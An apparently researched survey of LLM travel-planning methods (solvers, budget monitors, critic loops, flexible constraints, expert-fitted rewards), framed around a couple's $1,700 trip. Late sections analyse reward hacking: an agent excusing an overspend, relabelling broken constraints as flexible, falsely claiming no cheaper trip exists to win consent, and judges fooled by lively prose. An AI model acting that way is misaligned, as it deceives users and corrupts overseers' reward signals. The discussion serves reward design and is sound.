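The choice between a sum and a gate matters only if the reward has to teach the model to respect the budget. Some researchers argue that a program should instead guarantee any constraint that someone can write down. The language model should understand the request and judge what the traveller would enjoy, which programs do badly. The couple's limit of 1,700 dollars then never competes with their preference for a relaxed pace in the reward, because the program stops any plan over the limit from reaching them.

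Training can raise a pass rate, but the couple can't tell from a pass rate whether their own trip is affordable. The best trained model that searches and plans unaided still fails 37% of TravelPlanner's test requests. A program that adds up prices needs no training, and it can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it. In *AgentTravel*, Zhao, Feng and Li use the name "LLM as Translator" for an approach in which the model turns the request into formal constraints and a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying those constraints, builds the plan. They say this approach offers strong guarantees but is less suited to nuanced preferences.

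### From a request to a plan

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *ChinaTravel* that a solver system of this kind succeeded on 97% of TravelPlanner requests. They think this makes TravelPlanner too easy a test, because its requests follow templates with only five kinds of user constraint. Their own benchmark covers ten Chinese cities and adds 154 validation and 1,000 test requests collected through questionnaires. TravelPlanner has no field for constraints such as spending at most 1,000 yuan on food or reaching Shanghai before six on the second day.

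In their method, the model first rewrites the request in a small Python-like language. The food limit becomes a loop that adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner and compares the total with 1,000. A syntax checker sends errors back to the model for up to five rounds. The model also ranks the candidate places, and a search program uses that ranking to fill the itinerary one activity at a time. The program checks the translated constraints along with rules about the world, such as that each place must be in the right city. When a choice breaks a rule, the program backs up and tries another. For the couple, it would reject an Italian dinner that takes the total from 1,660 to 1,720 dollars and look for a cheaper one. The search is limited to five minutes per request.

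Without the search program, DeepSeek-V3 passed about 5% of the easy, computer-generated requests and 2.6% of the human-written validation requests. The table shows its results with the program, as percentages of all requests.

| Result | Easy | Human-written, validation | Human-written, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System delivered a plan | 75.3 | 51.9 | 44.6 |
| Plan passed every check | 52.6 | 37.0 | 23.3 |
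| Plan passed every check, with a correct translation supplied | 74.0 | 45.4 | 31.6 |

Shao and colleagues identify translation as the main bottleneck. That fits the easy requests, where a correct translation removes 45% of the failures. On the human-written requests, it removes only 13% and 11%. Even with a correct translation, the system delivered a plan for 58.4% of the validation requests, so the search seems to be the larger obstacle there, and more time or a better search method might help.

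Handing the whole trip to a general solver can be slower still. *To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju and Jiang, 2024) describes a system that writes the trip as linear equations and inequalities. When the *ChinaTravel* team adapted it, the number of constraints grew with the cube of the number of places. With 22 places and one-hour time slots, a two-day trip needed about 600,000 constraints. In 15 minutes, the solver found plans for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

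The very low scores for models alone are also out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Training helps them further. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved models' results on ChinaTravel through reinforcement learning on other planning problems with checkable answers.

### Leaving taste to the model's ranking

In ChinaTravel's method, the model accounts for preferences mainly by ranking places. To test this, Shao and colleagues took 50 easy requests that the system could already solve and added one of six preferences, such as maximising the number of attractions or minimising the hotel price. They compared a baseline that ignored the preference with a version that gave the model the preference before it ranked places. The ranking beat the baseline on five of the six preferences. It did worse on keeping journeys to restaurants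 short, which depends on where the traveller will be at mealtimes, information the model doesn't have when it ranks restaurants.

They also tried having the search program itself optimise the preference, written as a quantity to maximise or minimise, within the five-minute limit. They conclude that their formal language can express such goals but that planning for them needs more efficient algorithms.

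Pairs of preferences were harder. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the model's version won a comparison if its plan was better on at least one preference and no worse on the other, and lost if the reverse was true. Any other result was a tie, which counted as half a win. The score was 0.58 for spending a larger share of the budget on food while paying less for the hotel. It was 0.45 for two preferences about shorter journeys, which the team describes as good performance, although 0.5 is no better than ignoring the preferences. For shorter journeys and a cheaper hotel it was 0.10, which means the model's version lost at least 80% of those comparisons, since ties count as half a win.

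These results support in principle dividing the work between a program and a model, but suggest that the program should also handle preferences that can be expressed as numbers. A program can minimise journey times and hotel prices more reliably than a model can guess which places will lead to a low total. The model's judgement is more useful for wishes that can't be expressed as numbers, but none of the six preferences tested is of that kind.

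### Likes and dislikes as points

A solver can handle unstated wishes if something first turns them into numbers. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, infer them from reviews. Their dataset, RealTravel, combines TravelPlanner-style requests with the Google reviews of 1,155 prolific reviewers. For each person, a language model reads up to 25 substantial reviews, lists what the person liked and disliked about attractions, and keeps the five most important features of each kind. A recommender model narrows the candidates to 50 places. The language model then decides which features each attraction has, and the attraction's score is

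$$\text{score}_j = 10 \times (\text{liked features present}) + 20 \times (\text{disliked features absent})$$

Avoiding a dislike earns twice as much as providing a like, on the reasoning that bad experiences do more harm to a trip. An attraction with three of the five likes and none of the dislikes earns 130 points. The solver must respect the budget, room type and cuisine, and among the plans that do, it minimises

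$$C_{\text{total}} - B - \sum_j \text{score}_j$$

where *C* is the cost, *B* is the budget and the sum covers the chosen attractions.

With GPT-4o as the language model, the system passed 98.1% of the validation requests and 96.6% of the test requests. GPT-4o planning directly passed less than 1% of either. When the system used the review-based preferences, DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, more often rated its plans a good match for the traveller. But DeepSeek-V3 judged the plans against a profile built from the same likes and dislikes that the solver had optimised for. Its ratings therefore show that the plans fit the profile, but only the travellers could confirm that the profile was accurate.

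The formula leaves out much of what the couple care about. Attractions cost nothing in the published equations, while flights, hotels and meals earn no preference points. The solver can therefore pick the best-scoring attractions and, separately, the cheapest qualifying flights, rooms and restaurants. The couple would get the cheapest hotel of the right type, even if it was noisy. The equations allow two or three attractions a day and favor three, because an extra attraction can only add points. The profile could not include a wish for slower days anyway, because the instructions for reading reviews exclude personal scheduling.

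As intended, the solver keeps preferences from overriding the budget limit. Someone still has to decide how many points a liked feature is worth, so the problem of weighting preferences against each other remains.

### A monitor over a trained planner

Bui and colleagues take a middle course in HiMAP-Travel, the system that blocks overspending while a trained model plans. One copy of the model, the coordinator, assigns each day a city and a suggested share of the budget. Other copies plan the days in parallel. A shared ledger records the money spent, the restaurants and attractions already taken, and the transport used between cities. The ledger's program checks each booking before it takes effect and rejects any that would exceed the total budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible transport, so the model has to propose something else. If a planner can't make its day work, it reports the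 reason and the shortfall, and the coordinator tries a new assignment, up to three times in all.

The program doesn't check routes, cuisine, room type or minimum stays, so the model has to learn those. These are the final pass rates on the 180 validation requests when the team removed one part at a time:

| System | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.8% |
| Without reporting and reassigning | 48.9% |
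| Without parallel planning | 45.6% |
| Without the monitor | 43.2% |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8% |

About 17 fewer plans succeeded without the monitor and about 23 fewer without the coordinator, a difference too small to rank the two. But the coordinator only gives advice, and removing it mainly caused more budget failures, even with the monitor still in place. A monitor can block the last dinner booking, but it can't recover money already spent on earlier bookings, so staying within a budget requires planning ahead as well as enforcement.

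The monitor's own guarantee is also incomplete. On five-day trips, 91% of plans were still within budget on the last day, compared with 42% for a planner that worked through the days in order. A program that rejects every overspend should have kept all of them within budget. One possible reason it didn't is that the ledger relies on costs from the bookings the model proposes. Another is that the system returns its best attempt after three failed rounds.

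The monitor does not remove the trade-off from training either. The reward still adds preference scores to a validity term, without making those scores conditional on validity. A plan with the wrong room type, which the monitor ignores, can recover some of the loss by scoring well elsewhere.

### Generating, checking and trying again

A program can also leave the planning entirely to the model and release only plans that pass outside checks. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed this design and called the checking programs critics. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on TravelPlanner, with the travel information supplied, in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). One critic first checks the plan's format, and others check its constraints. A controller collects the errors they find, such as a stay shorter than the hotel's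 minimum, and sends them back to the model with the old plan. The loop ends when the plan passes every check or after ten rounds, a limit the team set because of cost.

The final pass rate on the 180 validation requests rose from 8.3% to 23.9% for GPT-4o and from 4.4% to 25.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The critics were the benchmark's own scripts, so every plan they approved was correct by the benchmark's standard. For the other three-quarters of requests, the traveller is told that the system found no valid plan, which is more useful than a faulty plan that looks finished.

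Ten attempts helped GPT-4o less than they would have if each had an independent 8.3% chance of success, which would have solved about 58% of requests. Part of the shortfall is because some requests are harder than others, but the model also repeated its mistakes. When Gundawar and colleagues deleted rejected lodgings from the information sent back to the model, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly improved.

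The loop did much worse on ChinaTravel. No model passed more than 7% of the easy requests, even with perfect checks, and after three to five rounds, each new round corrected at most one error. The loop cost $1.12 per request with GPT-4o, compared with $0.31 for the search method. Retries work better with some models than others. In tests by Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gained far more from error feedback on TravelPlanner than GPT-4o did in this loop.

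Checking only complete plans wastes effort, because a model may write all seven days before a critic finds that the first day's hotel is unsuitable. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured 106.7 seconds per request for GPT-5.4 with this kind of critic loop and 27.7 seconds without it. Bui and colleagues' system, which catches some errors during booking, took 72 seconds to plan a seven-day trip, compared with 190 seconds for the sequential planner.

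### What the guarantee covers

A solver guarantees that a plan meets the constraints it receives, but these may differ from what the traveller meant. In the first ChinaTravel table, the system delivered plans for 44.6% of the human-written test requests, but plans that met every requirement for only 23.3%. Nearly half of the delivered plans broke a requirement. On the validation requests, 29% of delivered plans did so. That share fell only to 22% when the requests were correctly translated into constraints, so the search program must also have released some faulty plans.

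Translations went wrong in several ways:

- The syntax checker encouraged models to drop constraints they couldn't express. GPT-4o wrote about two fewer per request than DeepSeek-V3.
- Models misread wishes that depend on context. "Local cuisine" means one thing in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and a child who can't eat spicy food rules out Sichuan restaurants. When a name had to be inferred like this, DeepSeek-V3 supplied the right one 76% of the time and GPT-4o 53%.
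- Models struggled to combine familiar ideas in new ways. They produced the right structure for 93% of the constraints whose form they had seen before, but for only 12% of the others, which made up 84% of the cases.

Specialised training can help when requests are predictable. Ju and Jiang's fine-tuned translator recovered the exact formal request about 91% of the time.

People who write the solver's equations can make the same kind of error. Every failure of Personal Travel Solver on the test requests involved cuisine, probably because its equation doesn't match TravelPlanner's check. The equation requires each restaurant to serve one of the requested cuisines, whereas the check requires each requested cuisine to appear at least once. If the couple asked for Italian and Mexican food, a trip with only Mexican meals would satisfy the equation and fail the check.

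If the couple accept a plan and their hotel then cancels, they would want a new hotel and otherwise the same trip, but they may not state this wish because it seems too obvious. The full-replanning system in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) uses one model call to extract the requirements and a fixed solver program to meet them. It isn't designed to keep the new plan close to the accepted one, so the couple might get a valid itinerary with different flights and restaurants.

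A translation can also be too strict. If the couple say they would like some rest after lunch, the model might turn this into a rule that nothing may happen between one and three o'clock on any day. If the only affordable flight home leaves at two, the solver will correctly report that no plan is possible under that rule, whereas a human agent would book the flight. When Qu and colleagues ran ChinaTravel's method with GPT-5.4 on free-form requests from real users, it returned a correctly formatted plan for only 1.8% of them. They attribute this mainly to the method treating ambiguous wishes as hard constraints.

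### Letting the traveller check the translation

Supporters can reply that these errors are at least visible. A translated request is a short list, such as "total at most $1,700", "one Italian dinner" and "no activities from one to three". The couple can read it in seconds and strike out the third line. They can't inspect a trained model like this to see how it weighs rest against a flight home.

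*LAPPI* (2025) builds a trip planner around this kind of correction. A language model proposes sights, gives each a value based on what the user says they like, and estimates how long a visit takes. A solver then finds the best route within the time available. The user can change the preferences or constraints and solve again until the result is satisfactory. A solver can also help when no plan exists. *AWARE-US* (2026), which studies requests that no option satisfies, includes a solver-based method that identifies constraints that can't all be met together and suggests repairs.

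Travellers will probably notice a wrong rule more easily than a missing one. The couple would see the ban on early-afternoon activities, but they might not notice that the list leaves out the Italian dinner, and they can't check for a relaxed pace they never thought to mention. An experiment could test this by introducing errors of each kind into correct translations and counting how many of each the travellers catch. Even with a perfect list, a solver can show that the dinner and the budget are incompatible but can't determine which one the couple would give up.

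## The case for finding out which requirements may bend

Only the couple can choose between the Italian dinner and the budget when the two conflict. Some researchers argue from cases like this that users should decide which requirements are hard constraints and which are soft preferences, and that a system should find out which are which before it settles on a plan. Sums, gates and solvers all start from a list of hard constraints, so a mistake in that list affects everything the model learns.

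Suppose two couples send the same request with a budget of 1,700 dollars. The first has exactly that much to spend, but the second chose a round number and would happily pay 1,785 for a quieter hotel. A reward that enforces the limit trains the model to withhold the quieter hotel from the second couple, while one that tolerates small overruns trains it to give the first a trip they can't afford. No weight or threshold suits both couples, because their requests are identical. The model could ask, but training gives it no reason to if the check stays the same whatever the couple answers. Judging from usage logs, few users seem to state detailed constraints at all, so the model has even more to find out.

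### One overspend under different rules

Benchmark designers disagree about how firm a budget is. TravelPlanner applies a strict limit. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of long planning tasks, also instructs the model to keep the total within the user's budget. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models plan from web pages and photographs, allows a 10% tolerance, but its sample code accepts totals up to one and a half times the budget.

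In Trip+, the budget is a hard constraint only if the user states a limit. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues use soft rules drawn from the traveller's profile, such as whether the hotel costs more than the city's median price and how many expensive meals the plan contains. *TREK* gives an overspent plan a score that falls exponentially. If *x* is the overspend as a fraction of the budget, the score is

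$$S = e^{-4x}$$

so a plan 25% over budget scores 0.37. But *TREK*'s main measure counts a plan only if it scores 1 on everything.

A trip that costs the couple 1,785 dollars is 5% over budget. The rules would treat it as follows:

| Rule | Highest total that passes | Result at $1,785 |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | $1,700 | Fails |
| *DeepPlanning* | $1,700 | Fails |
| VeriTrip, written rule | $1,870 | Passes |
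| VeriTrip, sample code | $2,550 | Passes |
| Trip+, limit stated | $1,700 | Fails |
| Trip+, no limit stated | None | Depends on hotel and meal prices |
| *TREK* | $1,700 | Scores 0.82, but the plan doesn't count |

TourPlanner's training formula would give the same trip 0.95.

If used as rewards, these rules would train models to behave differently. A model trained with a 10% tolerance could learn to treat 1,870 dollars as the limit, which moves the strict cap without making it more flexible. A model trained on *TREK*'s graded score alone could accept a loss of 0.18 for a larger gain elsewhere. Only the Trip+ rule depends on whether the user named a limit, and it still can't distinguish the two couples, because both named the same figure.

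Systems can also turn a request into a strict rule before planning begins. *ATLAS* (2025) is a planner made of several cooperating language-model agents. In one example, a traveller asks for help to "keep this journey within a budget of $1,400", and the agent that lists the constraints writes a rule that the total must not exceed $1,400. The traveller may have meant a strict limit, but the agent didn't ask.

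### How travel agents handle an unrealistic request

Human travel agents can ask clients which requirements may bend. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine agents, whose experience ranged from two to more than 40 years, about plans they had recently made for clients. They also interviewed eight travellers, aged 21 to 38, about recent trips. The travellers then spent about half an hour planning with each of two AI tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner, while thinking aloud. The team coded the transcripts to trace how constraints and preferences arose and changed.

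The travel agents said they questioned unworkable requests and proposed alternatives. One agent's clients wanted to visit the Maldives but had only four days, much of which the flights would take up. Another's had bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics and expected ordinary sightseeing. Agents also looked for priorities that clients hadn't stated. They sent forms, which clients often left incomplete, and then asked about memorable moments on past trips. When a client recalled a particular meal in Paris, the agent concluded that food mattered to them.

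The AI tools generally took requests at face value. One traveller wanted to stay in the north of an unfamiliar destination but also listed a waterfall in the south. Gemini put the waterfall in the plan without mentioning the conflict. Gemini also filled another traveller's conference hours with leisure activities. A third traveller mentioned a general interest in museums and got four museum visits in three days.

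Requirements became firmer as well as looser during planning. A mother who wanted child-friendly restaurants ruled one out after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited. A traveller planning a trip to Japan saw a photograph of red maple leaves and began choosing places for their autumn colour. A list of constraints fixed at the start would not have included either change.

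The study is too small to show how common any of this is. Sun and colleagues recruited travellers through their own institution and relied on well-reviewed agents' descriptions of their own practice. The travellers tried the tools in summer 2024, so their complaints are weak evidence about current models. Newer results from Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the problem remains. In Trip+, a model can reply with a plan, a question or a statement that no plan is possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected kind of reply in 85% of all turns, but in only 77% of cases where it should have asked a question about an ambiguous request.

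### Guessing which requirement matters least

*AWARE-US* tests whether a system can identify the requirement that a user would most readily give up. Each of its 122 car-buying tasks fixes four basics, such as the make and the type of transmission, and adds two or four requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum year. No car in the catalogue meets them all. Hidden weights set how much each added requirement matters, and GPT-5 wrote a short first-person description of a buyer with those priorities. The system talks to a simulated buyer, drops a requirement and recommends a car.

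A language model estimates the importance of the requirements in one of three ways:

- Local weighting asks about one requirement at a time and judges its importance from the wording of the answer.
- Global weighting reads the whole conversation and divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements.
- Pairwise ranking compares two requirements at a time, in both orders, and counts how often each one wins.

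Two baselines ignore importance: the solver-style method described earlier and a greedy method, which drops whichever requirement leaves the fewest cars to choose from.

In some tasks, dropping only one particular requirement produces a match, so a system could find the answer by searching the catalogue. The better test is a set of about 40 tasks with four requirements in which dropping any one of them works. Qwen3-8B, without special training, got these results:

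| Method | Dropped the right requirement | Also recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|
| Solver-style | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Greedy | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Global weighting | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Local weighting | 55.0% | 47.5% |

A random choice among the four would be right 25% of the time. The solver-style method always found a car, but it usually sacrificed something the buyer valued more. Pairwise ranking did badly partly because it missed requirements during the conversation, and in 30% of tasks it found a match without dropping any requirement.

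The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B first to answer questions as the buyer would and then to prefer dropping the right requirement over a wrong one. On the test tasks, the share of correct choices rose from 44% to 52% with local weighting and from 40% to 56% with global weighting. These percentages imply only 25 test tasks, so the two methods differ by one task after training.

*AWARE-US* treats a requirement as something to keep or drop entirely. But the couple who would pay 1,785 dollars for a quieter hotel wouldn't pay 5,000, and they wouldn't pay even 1,785 for a noisy one. A system that drops their budget accounts for their flexibility, but not for how much they would pay or what they would want in return.

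### Showing plans to find the trade-off

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, let a requirement bend only under a condition. In their example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept lower-rated ones if the meals were much cheaper. A revised request can express this as

$$c_i \lor (c_i^- \land c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the original condition, $c_i^-$ is a looser version and $c_j$ is the compensation. A restaurant then qualifies if it has a rating of 3.8, or a rating of 3.3 and an average meal price under 30 dollars.

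The experiment separates learning what the user would accept from planning the trip. An agent receives a request and can get up to ten units of feedback from a simulated user. Each answer to a question costs one unit, as does each judgement of a plan. The agent then submits a revised list of conditions, and a separate planner, Gemini 3.6 Flash, looks for a trip that meets them. A hidden profile assigns every possible plan *p* a utility *U*(*p*), in which strengths can offset weaknesses. One condition in the request is a deal-breaker, and the agent doesn't know which. The user accepts any plan that respects it and satisfies

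$$U(p) \ge U(p_0^*) - 0.05$$

where $p_0^*$ is the best plan that the original request allows. A trade-off therefore counts only if it leaves the traveller about as well off as the literal request would, or better off.

The travel version has 88 requests adapted from TravelPlanner. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of using the feedback by running Gemini 3.6 Flash as the agent and limiting it to one kind of interaction at a time. The first two columns of figures give results weighted by how far each plan's utility lies from the acceptance threshold.

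| Conditions given to the planner | Acceptable plans allowed | Allowed plans that are acceptable | Requests ending in an accepted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| No preference conditions | 100% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Revised without consulting the user | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Revised after asking questions | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Revised after showing pairs of plans | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |
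| Revised after showing single plans | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Correct trade-off supplied | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

Giving the planner one correct trade-off made it more than four times as likely to find a trip the user would accept. Asking users questions achieved little of that gain. Zhang and colleagues explain that people rarely know what they would trade until they see the options, which fits what travellers told Sun and colleagues.

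Before the agent shows a pair of plans, it states a guess about a trade-off that the pair will test. It might show the couple a 1,690-dollar trip with an Italian dinner and a plain hotel beside a 1,650-dollar trip with French food and a quiet hotel. If they choose the second trip, the requirement for Italian food can bend in return for a quiet hotel. Each pair uses two units of feedback, so the agent can test only five guesses. The agent ended with a meaningful trade-off in just 28 of the 88 requests, though in those cases its conditions were nearly as good as the correct ones. Single plans led to about eight more accepted trips than pairs, too small a difference to settle which is better.

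Limiting agents to showing plans did not clearly improve their results. Fourteen agents that chose their own mix of actions produced accepted plans for 10% to 47% of requests. They spent about three-quarters of their actions asking questions and checking plans themselves, and only a tenth showing plans. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each did about as well when choosing their own actions as when limited to showing plans.

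The size of the main effect also depends on how the team built the test. They kept only requests where they could build in a worthwhile trade-off, so the results show how much finding one can help, but not how often real requests contain one. The trade-offs they added leave the stated budget unchanged, so the experiment supports relaxing a restaurant rating more directly than it supports spending 1,785 dollars.

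To check the simulated user, the team asked 20 people to choose between plans on behalf of a described traveller. Most participants agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. This suggests that the simulated user weighs a given set of priorities much as people do, although the participants were not choosing trips for themselves.

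### Partial credit and second choices

In one example from *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel booking, the price limit can bend. The simulated user wants a hotel for under 300 dollars a night but would accept one under 400. The user mentions the higher limit only after the agent reports that nothing meets the lower one. A hotel under 400 dollars then gets full marks.

The travel half has 100 scenarios, each with two to four bookings and about 14 options per booking. For every impossible wish, the designers added a decoy that meets all the user's other wishes but not the fallback, which is the user's second choice. This makes it hard for an agent that never learns the fallback to pick the right option by luck.

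The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest overall travel score, got these average marks out of 1:

| Preference | Rule | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, but not stated at first | A miss earns 0 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A miss still earns 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | Meeting the fallback earns 1 | 0.61 |
| Prompted by new information | User reveals it once the agent mentions the feature | 0.65 |

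Partial credit inflates the score for flexible preferences. If a miss earned 0.5 on average, a score of 0.93 would mean that the model met about 86% of them, close to the 88% it met of firm ones. Fallbacks were harder for every model tested, because the agent has to notice that a preference is impossible to meet, say so and search again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met every preference in only 21% of travel scenarios.

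This kind of partial credit would give different rewards to plans C and D in the first GRPO example. If missing the Italian dinner earned 0.7 and exceeding the budget earned 0, training would favour plan D over the unaffordable plan C. Scoring plans this way requires knowing that the dinner is flexible, and *ACCORD* includes that information in the scenario.

Prompting models to find out more didn't reliably help. When the researchers told agents to declare any uncertainty about the user's wishes before each action, the Claude and GPT models' overall scores barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 100% to 57%. The paper concludes that models need training for this skill, which raises the question of what to reward as success.

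### Whether a flexible check invites excuses

A system that can reinterpret constraints can excuse its own failures, as the TravelPlanner agent did when it submitted a trip 216 dollars over budget. Training could make this more common if a plan passes whenever the model labels the broken constraint "flexible", because changing the label is easier than finding a cheaper hotel.

Supporters can reply that only the user's answer may change a check. If the couple agree to 1,785 dollars, the program replaces 1,700 with 1,785 and enforces the new limit just as strictly. The results from Zhang and colleagues partly support this rule. When the agent revised conditions without consulting the user, 19% of requests ended in an accepted plan, compared with 35% when it showed the user single plans. Following the original request literally led to an accepted plan 12% of the time, which was better than removing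 all the preference conditions but somewhat worse than revising conditions without consultation. The main reason for the rule is therefore to prevent excuses for broken requirements during training.

The rule doesn't stop an agent from getting permission by giving false information. The agent could tell the couple that no trip costs less than 1,700 dollars when one is available for 1,680. They might sincerely agree to pay more, but only because they believed the false claim. A reward that counted their agreement as permission would train the model to make such claims.

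A program can check the claim if it has the whole database. *TREK* includes 267 impossible tasks, in which a named place doesn't exist, no flight serves a required leg, or the budget is below the cost of the cheapest trip. A refusal counts as correct only if it gives the true cause, which the scoring program computes separately. GPT-5.6 refused correctly in 97% of these tasks, and the weakest model in 23%. A trainer could apply the same test before accepting the couple's new limit. Outside a closed database, no search can prove that a cheaper trip doesn't exist, so the test gives weaker protection for a system that books real travel.

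Even if a model's questions are honest, it might learn to ask for more money instead of looking for cheaper flights. Suppose a successful plan earns a reward of 1 and each question subtracts 0.05. A model that hasn't found an affordable trip then gains by asking whenever the chance of a yes is above 5%. *ACCORD* avoids this by attaching fallbacks only to wishes that no option can satisfy. But a reward that allowed changes only when the original request was impossible would also block trade-offs the user would welcome, such as a lower-rated restaurant with much cheaper meals.

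The acceptance rule from Zhang and colleagues is one way to allow those trade-offs. The model would earn reward for changing a condition only if the user liked the resulting plan about as much as the best plan under the original request. A model that had failed to search would gain little by asking for a bigger budget, because the program would compare its plan with the cheaper trip the model had missed. The trainer would have to find the best original plan for every training request, which is feasible with a small database but takes a lot of computation with a large one.

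Training also needs a simulated user to answer thousands of questions, and one that agrees too readily would let the model exceed every budget. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the hidden profile determines each answer and a language model only puts it into words. In *ACCORD*, a language model answers from written instructions, and a second model call checks that the answer is consistent with them. A fixed profile is safer for training because persuasive writing can't change its limits, but it can still overstate or understate how much more a real couple would pay.

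## How far preference scores can be trusted as rewards

The couple never mentioned that they want a relaxed pace, so asking them which requirements may bend doesn't produce a score for it. To teach the model this preference, a trainer needs a score for how well each plan suits them, and that score has to stay reliable while training pushes it up. This is harder than scoring existing plans. A judge that rates lively descriptions highly may rank existing plans sensibly if the better planners also happen to write well. But once its ratings become the reward, the model can raise its reward by improving the descriptions without changing the trip.

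The fullest test of this problem on travel plans is TripScore, which Qu and colleagues built at the online travel agency Trip.com.

### What people ask a trip planner for

In one month of logs from Trip.com's trip-planning web application, covering more than 300,000 requests, 39.3% of users gave only destinations and a duration, 38.3% wrote a request in their own words, and 22.4% used a checklist of detailed constraints. Most travel benchmarks resemble the checklist requests. For users who gave only destinations and a duration, a reward based on stated constraints would measure little beyond whether the trip works at all.

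TripScore has 1,000 minimal test requests and 219 free-form ones, such as planning around a meeting or following a Harry Potter trail. The model receives the relevant flights, hotels and attractions, so it doesn't have to search. To give the minimal requests preferences to score, Qu and colleagues added wishes about budget, pace, physical effort and types of attraction, drawn at random from a fixed list. These requests therefore test whether a model follows stated preferences, but not whether it can guess what the original users wanted, because nobody asked those users.

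### A gate that leaves out the budget

The reward has three levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if a format check fails}\\ 0 & \text{if the format passes but a commonsense check fails}\\ 2 + w_3 S_{\text{soft}} + w_4 S_{\text{pref}} & \text{if everything passes}\end{cases}$$

The format checks test, among other things, whether names and departure times match the supplied data. The commonsense checks cover details such as opening hours and whether each activity is in the traveller's city that day. The soft score measures general quality, such as how close together the day's stops are, and the preference score measures how well the plan fits the user's wishes. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and have positive weights. A plan that passes the checks gets a reward of at least 2, while one that fails gets at most 0, regardless of quality.

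The gate stops a high preference score from making up for a closed museum, but it doesn't cover everything the couple would call a hard constraint. In the minimal requests, "budget" means a class of hotel, such as five stars for a high-end trip, and the plan earns preference marks for matching it. If the couple typed their 1,700-dollar limit into a free-form request, it would affect the reward only through a language model's 0-to-5 rating of how well the plan fulfils the request. That rating has a published weight of 1.4, so each point adds 0.28. A plan that lost two points for overspending would lose 0.56, and could make that up through the soft score, which can add as much as 1.

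### Weights from 203 travel experts

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional trip designers. Three experts familiar with the destination judged each of 1,468 pairs of feasible plans, each choosing one plan or neither. The team excluded pairs without a majority winner from the fitting, then searched a grid of values for 13 weights to find the combination whose scores agreed most often with the experts' choices. Because the grid allows about 133 million combinations, they used cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

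For minimal requests, the resulting weights give each item this maximum effect on a feasible plan's reward:

| Item | Scored by | Maximum effect |
|---|---|---|
| Days neither too full nor too empty | Program | 0.25 |
| Nearby attractions grouped together | Program | 0.25 |
| Same hotel throughout a city | Program | 0.18 |
| Good use of daytime | Program | 0.14 |
| No repeated attractions | Program | 0.07 |
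| Variety of attractions | Language model | 0.07 |
| Famous landmarks | Language model | 0.04 |
| Preferred pace | Program | 0.03 |
| Preferred hotel class | Program | 0.03 |
| Preferred physical effort | Program | 0.03 |
| Preferred types of attraction | Program | 0.01 |

The personal wishes have a combined weight of only 0.1. The search chose the lowest preference weight on the grid, and the team found that lower weights didn't significantly improve agreement. Either the experts paid little attention to wishes that a program had attached at random, or the formulas measured those wishes badly. On free-form requests, however, the search chose the highest weight available, 1.4.

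The weights could lower the score of a plan that suits the couple. The first item in the table penalises days with less than four hours of activities. If their idea of a relaxed holiday is three hours of sights a day, such a plan can gain at most 0.03 for pace and loses 0.25 for days that are too empty. The experts' choices reflect what makes a good trip for most people, which is useful when users state no wishes but can penalise plans that meet an unusual wish.

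### What 60% agreement is worth

TripScore's fitted score agreed with the experts' majority on 60.29% of pairs when Gemini 3 Flash supplied the language-model ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language-model judge that compared two plans directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 60.09%. This difference is too small to show that either is better, since the 95% interval for TripScore's agreement runs from 53.4% to 66.7%. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro inside TripScore raised its agreement to 61.22%, which is also too close to the judge's result to distinguish the two.

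The fitted score has a practical advantage, though, because it rates each plan on its own, whereas a pairwise judge needs up to 28 comparisons to cover a group of eight plans. Judges can also score plans one at a time, but they often give two plans the same score, and group-relative training can't learn from a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 tied about 30% of all pairs and agreed with the experts on 62% of the rest.

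The experts themselves often disagreed. Two experts gave the same answer on 71.7% of pairs, and all three did on 59.0%. Qu and colleagues therefore estimate how well TripScore would agree with the experts if their answers contained no mistakes. They assume that each pair has one correct answer out of three (the first plan, the second or neither), that every expert finds it with the same probability *r*, and that mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong answers. Two experts then agree with probability

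$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.717 gives *r* = 0.839. If TripScore finds the correct answer with probability *m*, its agreement with an expert is

$$0.839\,m + \frac{0.161\,(1-m)}{2}$$

and setting this to 0.603 gives *m* = 0.689. TripScore would then be right 69% of the time, or 82% as often as an expert.

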